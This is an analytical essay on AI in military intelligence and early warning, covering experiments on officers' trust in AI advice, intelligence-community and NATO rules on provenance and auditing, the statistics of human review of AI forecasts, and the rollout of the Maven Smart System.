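Advocates of transparency often expect it to make people trust machines more appropriately. The best evidence on military users comes from *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They built a realistic copy of an AI system that militaries use to select targets and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

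In a University of Haifa project, participants had to decide whether to approve strikes. Some received target information from an AI system, others from human intelligence officers. The project's page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists two possible outcomes. People might defer to the machine because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because they worry about AI's limits and who would be accountable for an error.

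Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no sign of automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The gap in approval disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The wording in the paper's abstract is slightly more cautious, saying only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to AI. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

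The study suggests that officers respond to seeing the evidence for a recommendation, but it gives little reason to think that they would respond in the same way to Shapley values or a diagram of a network. A reader of the paper pointed out on Schneier's blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026) that the second experiment showed participants three items of source data for each strike. That is closer to provenance than to an account of how the algorithm works.

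The reader's description also suggests that the first experiment had no such data and the second always did. If so, the estimated effect of the explanations comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The gap between officers' willingness to follow AI and human advice could also have closed because they became more willing to follow the AI, or because the details made them more doubtful about strikes that human colleagues recommended.

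Another reader doubted that people behave in an experiment as they do in a war, and quoted the paper's own mention of reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Participants in a study have no commander waiting and no queue of further targets. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations. The study also concerned strikes, and an officer reluctant to kill people on a machine's advice might be willing to send an extra satellite over a border.

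### Acceptance and good judgement

Even if explanations make people accept more advice, their decisions may not improve. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are sound and 30 are mistaken. Without explanations, officers accept 50 of the sound ones and 10 of the mistaken ones. They also correctly reject 20, so they make 70 good decisions. After the developers add explanations, the officers accept 75 recommendations instead of 60. Here are two ways this could happen:

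| | Sound advice accepted | Mistaken advice accepted | Total accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Explanations that inform | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75 | 85 |
| Explanations that only reassure | 55 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 75 | 65 |

Acceptance rises by the same amount in both cases, but the officers' decisions get better in one and worse in the other. To tell the two apart, researchers need test cases with known answers, including some in which the machine is wrong. *Black Box Warfare* compared strike approvals by source, and its abstract describes the evaluations as "more thoughtful". Approval rates alone cannot show whether the participants approved the right strikes. According to the same reader of the paper, people who were more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives, though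 none of these traits affects whether a target is lawful.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that researchers have also tried to reduce people's reluctance to use an algorithm by letting them control its output. Someone who can adjust a forecast by a few points may feel more comfortable with it without understanding it any better.

People may also ignore available explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders, using an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate.

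Lending is very different from military intelligence, but warning services have incentives too. If a manager rewards analysts for the number of reports they finish, some may never open the source passages. An agency could put the main passage beside each claim, so that analysts see it without asking. A survey of trust cannot measure analysts' judgement, but the agency could do so during training by giving them a few drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch with and without the passages.

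### What the rules demand

US intelligence agencies already have detailed rules on sources and uncertainty, most of which predate today's AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how current they are and whether deception is possible. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations and explain any change from an earlier assessment. Where appropriate, they should also say what signs would change their minds.

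The standards tie words to probabilities on a seven-step scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence, and analysts are not allowed to combine the two in one sentence. An intelligence service could judge an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it has no sources near the border.

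The scale works well for everyday assessments but poorly for rare events. If an alarm raises the estimated chance of war from 0.5 to 7 per cent, the estimate has grown 14-fold, but the wording changes only from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely". A reader could easily miss that the new figure justifies closer surveillance. Printing the number and the base rate beside the term would solve this.

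A newer standard explains how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. A citation to a chatbot is weaker than one to a document because the same question may get a different answer later. To let others check the work, an analyst would have to save the question, the model's version, the answer and the documents the model retrieved.

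In January 2025, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set broader rules for AI in the intelligence agencies. Agencies had to track the provenance of each AI model, enter it in a central registry and audit it periodically. Staff had to be able to trace outputs back to the input data as far as practicable, and to challenge and reject AI findings. Agencies also had to tell recipients when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they received. With such a notice, officers might have questioned the false report about the Chinese ship sooner.

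The directive had large exceptions. An agency could leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, and could waive minimum practices for managing risk if it reported the waiver. Most of the rules did not apply to free public AI tools that an agency used unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The agencies also audited their own systems, and the directive gave only intelligence personnel the ability to review the results.

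The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is that AI should be traceable, which means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Responsible Statecraft objects that the principles do not explain what should happen when traceability conflicts with the pace of operations, and argues that people cannot verify targets fast enough for 1,000 strikes a day.

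The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts much more weight on speed. One of its goals is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This could give analysts better tools sooner, but an auditor who needs three months to test a model may finish after the military has replaced it. Automated tests that run on every new version would help if someone has prepared them in advance.

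NATO's six AI principles, from 2021, include explainability and traceability. They call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and leave NATO or individual countries to check this. The principles are political commitments, so a citizen or a court cannot enforce them directly.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a government also uses such a system for a civilian purpose, like planning humanitarian aid, the Act can apply to that use, but it does not list conflict forecasting among the high-risk uses, which carry the strictest duties on documentation and human oversight. The operator of a European early warning system could therefore comply with the Act while explaining very little about how the system works.

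Together, these rules require much more of the analyst who writes the assessment than of the operator who would have to open a model to outsiders.

### The case against full disclosure

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a warning system secret. A full record of where its information came from could reveal that an agency has broken a particular code or recruited someone in a ministry. The adversary would then change the code or arrest the source, leaving the agency with less information for future warnings.

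Adversaries could also exploit a published model. If the Taliban had known how much weight Raven Sentry gave to weather and moonlight, they could have attacked on nights it rated as safe. An army that knew which radio channels a model monitored could fill them with routine chatter before an invasion.

Some indicators are harder to manipulate than others. An army can leave its phones at home, but it needs fuel, ammunition and medical care to invade, and these are hard to hide. An operator could therefore publish its accuracy and the general types of data it uses, while keeping the exact sources and weights secret. Public projects such as VIEWS have less to keep secret because they forecast mostly from published data.

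A third objection is that a model simple enough to understand may be less accurate. The evidence for this is weak in conflict forecasting. Simple rules did very well in the VIEWS contest, and DynAttn scored better than less open models in its own test. The objection is more persuasive for language models, because the best AI systems roughly match expert forecasters on general questions and no small set of readable rules is known to do the same.

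In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect future AI to propose military strategies so original that commanders cannot understand them. They compare these strategies to the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. An explanation of such a strategy might be plausible and comforting but have little to do with how the AI arrived at it, and a commander at war would have no time to check whether it was accurate. They note that leaders who questioned an AI's logic in a simulated Taiwan crisis in 2024 made slower decisions.

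Hill and Blair want several independently built AI systems to work on each problem, instead of relying on explanations. If the systems agree, their recommendation goes to the commander. If they disagree, people investigate. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only after two separate calculations give the same result.

Agreement between systems is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If three systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. But if all three read the same intelligence database, and stale entries mislead them all in 5 per cent of cases, they will agree on a wrong answer at least 50 times in 1,000. A warning service may also wait years for one clear result to check its systems against, whereas artillery crews can compare their calculations with known physics and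 see where the shells land.

The proposal is also poorly suited to the problem it is meant to solve. Most systems would miss an original strategy, so they would probably disagree about it. The decision would then return to people who, by Hill and Blair's account, cannot understand the strategy or trust an explanation of it.

Their point about time is much weaker for strategic warning, where analysts may have weeks to examine the evidence, than for missile warning, where crews have minutes. A service could reasonably require full provenance for a forecast of war in six months, and rely more on advance testing for an alarm that requires an immediate response.

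### Audit by cleared outsiders

The operator of a secret system can still show all of it to a few people with security clearances, which governments already give to inspectors general, parliamentary committee staff and outside scientists. Marwala proposes independent international bodies with the power to assess high-risk systems, and shared standards that would not force states to reveal sensitive capabilities. Few states would give foreign inspectors access to their best intelligence, so national auditors seem more realistic for classified systems, and an international body could begin with public ones.

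A useful audit would start with a complete list of forecasts, including alarms that analysts rejected. The auditors could compare the stated probabilities with what happened. They could then trace a random sample of warnings back to the original reports and test whether the system detects stale, duplicated or planted records. They should audit the version in current use, since results for an older model may no longer apply.

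An operator can also prove when it made a forecast without revealing what it predicted. Software can turn the forecast and some random characters into a short code, which the operator publishes immediately. When the operator later releases the forecast and the random characters, anyone can run them through the same software and check that the code matches. This would have settled when Rhombus Power made its forecast about Ukraine. An operator could still register many contradictory forecasts and reveal only the correct one, so the rules would have to require it to show the auditor all of them.

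Even a complete audit of a warning system will leave a lot of uncertainty because wars are rare. If six of 20 alarms were right, the measured precision is 30 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. Auditors would need many years of records to narrow that range. Meanwhile, they can learn more from the traced sample, since a single warning may contain dozens of claims to check against their sources.

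The public would still have to trust auditors whose evidence it cannot see. The auditors could safely publish some results, such as the number of alarms, the share that proved right and the share of sampled claims that matched their sources, without naming a country or a source. If an agency refused to release even these figures after several years, it would be hard to believe that the agency was only protecting its methods.

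## What the human analyst adds, and when the check fails

Most advocates and critics of AI-supported warning want a human expert to make and sign the final assessment. The expert's signature improves the warning only if the expert has done work that could have changed the assessment. Researchers have run several experiments on how people treat a machine's advice, including one with West Point cadets and one with German soldiers.

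### What a final assessment involves

In a hypothetical example, a system drafts a warning that a country has a 40 per cent chance of attacking its neighbour within a month. The draft lists three reasons: a brigade has left its base, fuel deliveries to the border have risen, and state television has become more hostile.

The analyst first opens the original report behind each reason. This might reveal that the reports of the brigade's move and the fuel deliveries both come from one satellite image, or that the fuel figure is a year old.

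The analyst then considers rival explanations. The brigade could be preparing to attack, taking part in an exercise or trying to frighten the neighbour into a concession. An empty base and hostile broadcasts fit all three, so they hardly help the analyst choose between them. Stocks of blood near the border would suggest an attack, because an army needs them for a war but rarely for an exercise. If collectors have looked for such stocks and found none, that counts against an attack, but a draft built from reports of events may well leave out that finding.

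The analyst may also have information that the model lacks, for example that the two foreign ministers agreed last night to meet, or that the brigade goes to the border every spring to help with floods.

The analyst then states how likely an attack is and how much confidence the evidence deserves. NATO doctrine reserves high confidence for good information from several kinds of collection, and uses low confidence when the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) applied this doctrine in an experiment. Because two of the three reasons come from the same satellite image, the analyst might lower the probability to 20 per cent and report low confidence.

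Checking a warning takes time, and the check is pointless unless the analyst has the authority to stop the warning. Analysts who must explain every rejection to a manager, but never an approval, will soon approve warnings by default.

Someone who merely approves a finished draft corrects a place name, finds the argument plausible and signs. This would satisfy a rule that requires "human review" just as well as the full assessment would. Officials found the error in the report about the Chinese ship only when they went back to the underlying intelligence.

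People who work with language models fall into similar habits without being told to. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes 14 three-person teams that used a language model to forecast real events. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it.

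### Relying on a machine too much or too little

People can rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) or reject it more than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion), and both errors have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

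Horowitz and Kahn measured such behaviour by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

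After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, participants were more willing to follow an AI than a person.

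Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a single score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

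The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often they were wrong to, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The top of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. A result in the appendix comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI score increased.

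### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
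| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (estimate) | 8% | 18% |

The figures for wrong advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The 14 and 23 per cent come from the paper's summary tables, but a later passage gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

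Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. On the lower count, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

The results for correct advice are much harder to use. The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' easier AI rounds (229 of 516) and 45 per cent of the public's. The AI should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. Since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, correct advice would have contradicted them in perhaps 60 of those 258 rounds, or 120 if the time limit doubled their errors. The 229 therefore seem to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, which is not aversion.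 So the study does not show that people reject correct advice more often than they accept bad advice.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the experiment as good news about training. But the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, and the public's practice score of 52 per cent was about what guessing would produce. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. AI background made no significant difference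 in that analysis, which counts against the theory that learning about AI protected the cadets.

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Another, Laura Resnick Samotin, works at West Point. The Israeli experiments on strike approvals also found no sign of automation bias. This gives some reason to think that soldiers are less credulous than critics fear, although neither study involved strategic warning.

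Recognising a wing shape in ten seconds has little in common with judging whether a government will go to war. The answer is in the picture, so a participant needs no sources or political knowledge to find it. A warning analyst may wait months to learn who was right, and sometimes never finds out.

The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a warning service, this kind of automation bias leads to missed crises. An analyst who reviews only the countries a model has flagged will not find one it should have flagged but didn't, however carefully they check each alarm.

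### Intelligence analysis with and without AI

An experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich was closer to an analyst's normal work. Nitzl and colleagues recruited 30 students from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies, all serving soldiers. They excluded one student for technical reasons, which left 14 who used AI and 15 who did not.

Every participant received the same 50 news articles and had to brief a military leader on the April 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that conventional bombs had hit a store of gas belonging to insurgents. About a third of the articles dealt directly with the attack, a third mentioned it in passing and the rest were irrelevant. Some were in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian.

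The AI group used deepCOM, a tool that answered questions in ordinary language with cited sources, summarised articles, and marked names, places and dates. The other group had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions and name a source for each, then five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt.

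Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking an average of three hours and 49 minutes. The researchers scored participants by how closely their answers matched the analysts'.

The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the other group 11.5. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The AI group's probabilities were also somewhat closer to the experts', with an average distance of 0.85 on the study's scale, compared with 1.04 for the other group. The AI group's confidence was no closer to the experts' than the other group's was.

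The gains were clearest for short factual questions, such as how many people the attack had injured. On questions that needed an argument or a comparison of conflicting accounts, the AI group did not do significantly better. A more serious weakness was that the tool always found some passage that seemed to fit, so it answered both trick questions wrongly. One of these asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, when none had.

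The experiment does not show that AI can do four hours of expert work in 30 minutes, because the AI group's work was not of the same standard and nobody tested the experts with the tool. Nitzl and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the comparison points to a time saving. The experts' answers counted as correct by definition, so a participant who improved on them would have lost points. The experiment had 29 participants, one scenario and an older language model, so the exact size of the gain is not a good guide to what a current system would do.

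One of the four researchers, Sascha Krstanovic, worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The researchers declared no conflict of interest, and the article describes deepCOM as proprietary without naming its supplier. It should have named the supplier, because a supplier would benefit from a favourable result.

Even so, the pattern is useful for deciding how to divide work between the tool and the analyst. The tool helped people find facts quickly but helped least with ambiguous evidence, where a final assessment matters most.

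### When people and AI do better together

The Bundeswehr experiment compared people who had AI with people who did not, but like most studies, it did not test whether the AI would have done better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put a typical assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unaided people.

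Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In these, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents carried out most of the review, with small checks by the researchers, so some coding errors are likely. But a conventional review by the same team in 2024, based mostly on older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

The 2024 results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A strong analyst seems able to ignore the AI's bad advice and use the rest, while a weaker one often overrules the AI when it is right.

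A weaker partner can still improve a forecast if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and an analyst's by 12, and neither is consistently too high or too low. The smallest typical error that any weighted average of the two can achieve is:

error² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two typical errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are unrelated, the combined forecast is off by 7.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 9.3. At about 0.83, the analyst adds nothing, because the analyst also makes almost every mistake the model makes.

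*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found this effect with the roles reversed. The study added forecasts from four language models to existing forecasts, mostly from prediction markets and groups of human forecasters, on 4,974 questions. The best of these models had an error about 25 per cent higher than the existing forecasts. Combining them, with weights learned from earlier questions, still reduced the error by 3.35 per cent. The models contributed more where few people were trading or forecasting, which suggests that a second opinion may help most for countries that get little attention.

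Such weights require a record of how well the analyst and the AI each perform, and a warning service has hardly any record for new wars. Byun and Wilder (2026) studied this situation mathematically in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is can benefit from any new information it provides. Someone who knows only that the AI is better than useless can be sure of a benefit if it tends to err in the opposite direction from them. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit is certain only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh their shared errors.

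### The case against giving people the last word

If the machine is better than the person checking it, the check can make the result worse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analysed a simple procedure. A person and a machine judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides. With human accuracy h and machine accuracy m, and no overlap in their errors, the procedure is right with probability:

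hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent, the procedure is right about 83 per cent of the time, better than either alone. But if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the procedure is right only about 87 per cent of the time, because people overrule too many of its correct answers.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on six real datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements, but the machine alone did better than the method on all six datasets.

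Business forecasting provides evidence on a much larger scale. Companies often let staff adjust statistical sales forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reports that many changes were tiny, as if forecasters wanted to show they were still doing their job. Sales staff learn within weeks whether a change helped, but warning analysts rarely find out, so they have less chance to lose the habit of making such changes.

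People may also intervene in the wrong places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites an estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges systematically misjudge the risk that a defendant will misbehave. The best AI systems are now roughly level with expert forecasters on general questions, so an agency that lets any analyst change any forecast will probably make some good forecasts worse.

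Defenders of the human check reply partly that someone must be accountable. Berger and colleagues themselves want a person to approve every decision, because the law and professional rules require it, people trust it more, and even advanced AI fails unexpectedly. A government that mobilises its army on a false warning owes its citizens an explanation from someone who can be questioned and dismissed. This is a good reason to require human approval even when it does not improve accuracy. It is a weaker reason if the person had ten minutes and no real power to refuse, because the agency can then blame that person even though nobody made the judgement.

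The other reply is that a model's past record may not apply to a new situation. All the comparisons above come from tasks with many cases and clear answers, but a war may begin for reasons that no earlier war shared. An analyst may also know something that makes the record irrelevant. If two governments signed a withdrawal agreement an hour ago, a forecast based on last month's troop movements is out of date.

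Human discretion can also correct a fault that a model repeats in every case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help decide which calls to investigate. It reports that the gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated was 9 per cent when staff made the decisions, compared with 20 per cent under the algorithm alone.

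OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, advises people to change a statistical forecast only when they have important information that the model lacks, and to write down why. Small adjustments tend to reduce accuracy. Under that rule, an analyst could lower a forecast because of the withdrawal agreement, but could not lower it from 12 to 10 per cent just because 12 feels high.

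A warning service can send the decision-maker both the model's probability and the analyst's, with the analyst's reason for any difference. The analyst remains responsible for the warning, and the service can later score both probabilities for accuracy. If analysts' changes turn out to improve forecasts for new wars but not for existing ones, the service can limit the changes to new wars.

### When reviewer and model share a source

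The value of a check depends on what the reviewer looks at. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 brigades, of which 100 have moved towards a border. It detects 90 of these but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 that stayed, so half of its alarms are false. A reviewer then checks each alarm, confirms 90 per cent of the true ones and, when using separate sources, wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false ones.

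If a false alarm comes from a faulty database entry and the reviewer consults the same database, the entry will appear to confirm the alarm.

| | True alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Reviewer uses separate sources | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Half of the false alarms come from the shared database | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
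| All of the false alarms come from the shared database | 81 | 90 | 47% |

With separate sources, the check raises the share of correct alarms from 50 to 90 per cent. If half of the false alarms come from the shared database, the share rises only to 62 per cent. If all of them do, the check is slightly worse than no check, because the reviewer still rejects nine true alarms.

The reviewer may work just as hard in every case. A commander who sees that a human has confirmed the alarm, and assumes the human used separate sources, will think the alarm is 90 per cent likely to be right when the true figure could be below half. Adding a second or third reviewer with the same database would not help.

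### Ways to improve the check

The simplest remedy is to have analysts write down their own probability and main reasons before they see the machine's, so that their mistakes don't follow from its mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues found that when they showed language models the existing forecast first, the value the models could add fell by about half. The finding is about language models, but an analyst who has just read "40 per cent" will probably also find it hard to form an independent estimate.

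Having analysts answer before they see the AI's advice does not fully prevent automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and members of the public still followed the AI in an estimated 18 per cent of the easier rounds in which it was wrong. Answering first also takes longer, so a service might reserve it for warnings that could lead to a large or risky response.

A large disagreement between the analyst and the machine can then trigger a closer look, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested. A second analyst should judge the case without knowing who gave which answer. Otherwise, a junior analyst may side with a senior colleague, or with the machine if managers are known to favour it.

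Consulting a second source makes the reviewer less dependent on the database shared with the system. The system can list the sources behind each draft, and the service can require the reviewer to consult at least one that is not on the list. For a reported troop movement, this could be a new satellite image or a call to a military attaché. If no separate source exists, the reviewer should lower the stated confidence instead of treating a second reading of the same report as confirmation.

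Asking a language model to argue against the common view is easier but less reliable. Byun and Wilder had language models predict the results of 43 social science experiments. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of human forecasters. Telling the models to reason like a contrarian changed the correlation to about −0.3, which is useful for a second opinion, but it also made their predictions worse. Other instructions left the correlation positive.

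Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. A service could insert a few false claims into drafts during normal work, provided it removes them before the report goes out. Such tests matter more as systems improve, because people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

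The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60 per cent. If they also catch nine real errors in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 15, of which six got through. This estimate is rough, because the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A service should also plant errors of omission, for example by removing a country from the list of alarms to see whether anyone asks about it.

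Training may help, although the cadet study does not prove it. The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI could increase reliance on it, so a one-day introduction to chatbots might do harm. Practice on past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the AI was badly wrong, would give analysts the feedback that their normal work lacks. An agency could test this by randomly choosing which analysts take the course first and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

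These remedies work only if analysts have enough time. The experts in the Bundeswehr experiment needed almost four hours to assess a single incident from 50 articles. At that rate, a service with 122 alarms a year would need about 470 hours, a little over a quarter of one analyst's working year. If a language model drafted 20 reports a day, assessing them all fully would occupy about ten analysts. A service with fewer analysts would have to choose which drafts to assess fully. It could send out the rest marked as unreviewed instead of having analysts sign them quickly, which readers could mistake for an assessment.

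## From warning to the commander's decision

Before a warning reaches a commander, other people and programs have chosen the evidence behind it. The commander may have weeks or only minutes to respond. In many US and NATO headquarters, the warning can now appear on a shared digital map that also shows suggested responses.

### Maven in headquarters

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance footage, so that staff would not have to watch screens all day. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which also helps users decide how to respond. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. The system combined several data feeds on one map, replacing eight or nine separate systems. With three clicks, a user could turn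 an object on the map into a recorded detection. The software then proposed courses of action, and the user could select one and start carrying it out on the same screen.

Officers can also use the map for warning. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, which relays a report in The Times, gives the example that Maven would quickly flag it if Russia moved soldiers from its 76th Air Assault Division close to the Estonian border. The article adds that the system promises to cut NATO's decision and reaction times from hours to minutes. A commander would learn from such an alert where the soldiers are, but not why they are there.

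By March 2026, every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Each of these headquarters runs operations in a region or a field such as transport. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

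NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. A year later, when only some headquarters had it, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to an announcement NATO's Joint Warfare Centre published on 12 August, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

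The milestone means the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's security board separately cleared it for the classified network. The announcement gives no figures for false alerts or missed troop movements, so it is not evidence that the system warns accurately.

The system has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. But Colonel Arnel David, who leads the project, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that many of his peers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

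Some allies want alternatives. The French army has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for a replacement for Palantir's products within two years, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Both moves are partly meant to reduce dependence on an American supplier. Separate systems could also help with warning, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. But allies with different maps may waste the first hours of a crisis arguing over whose is right.

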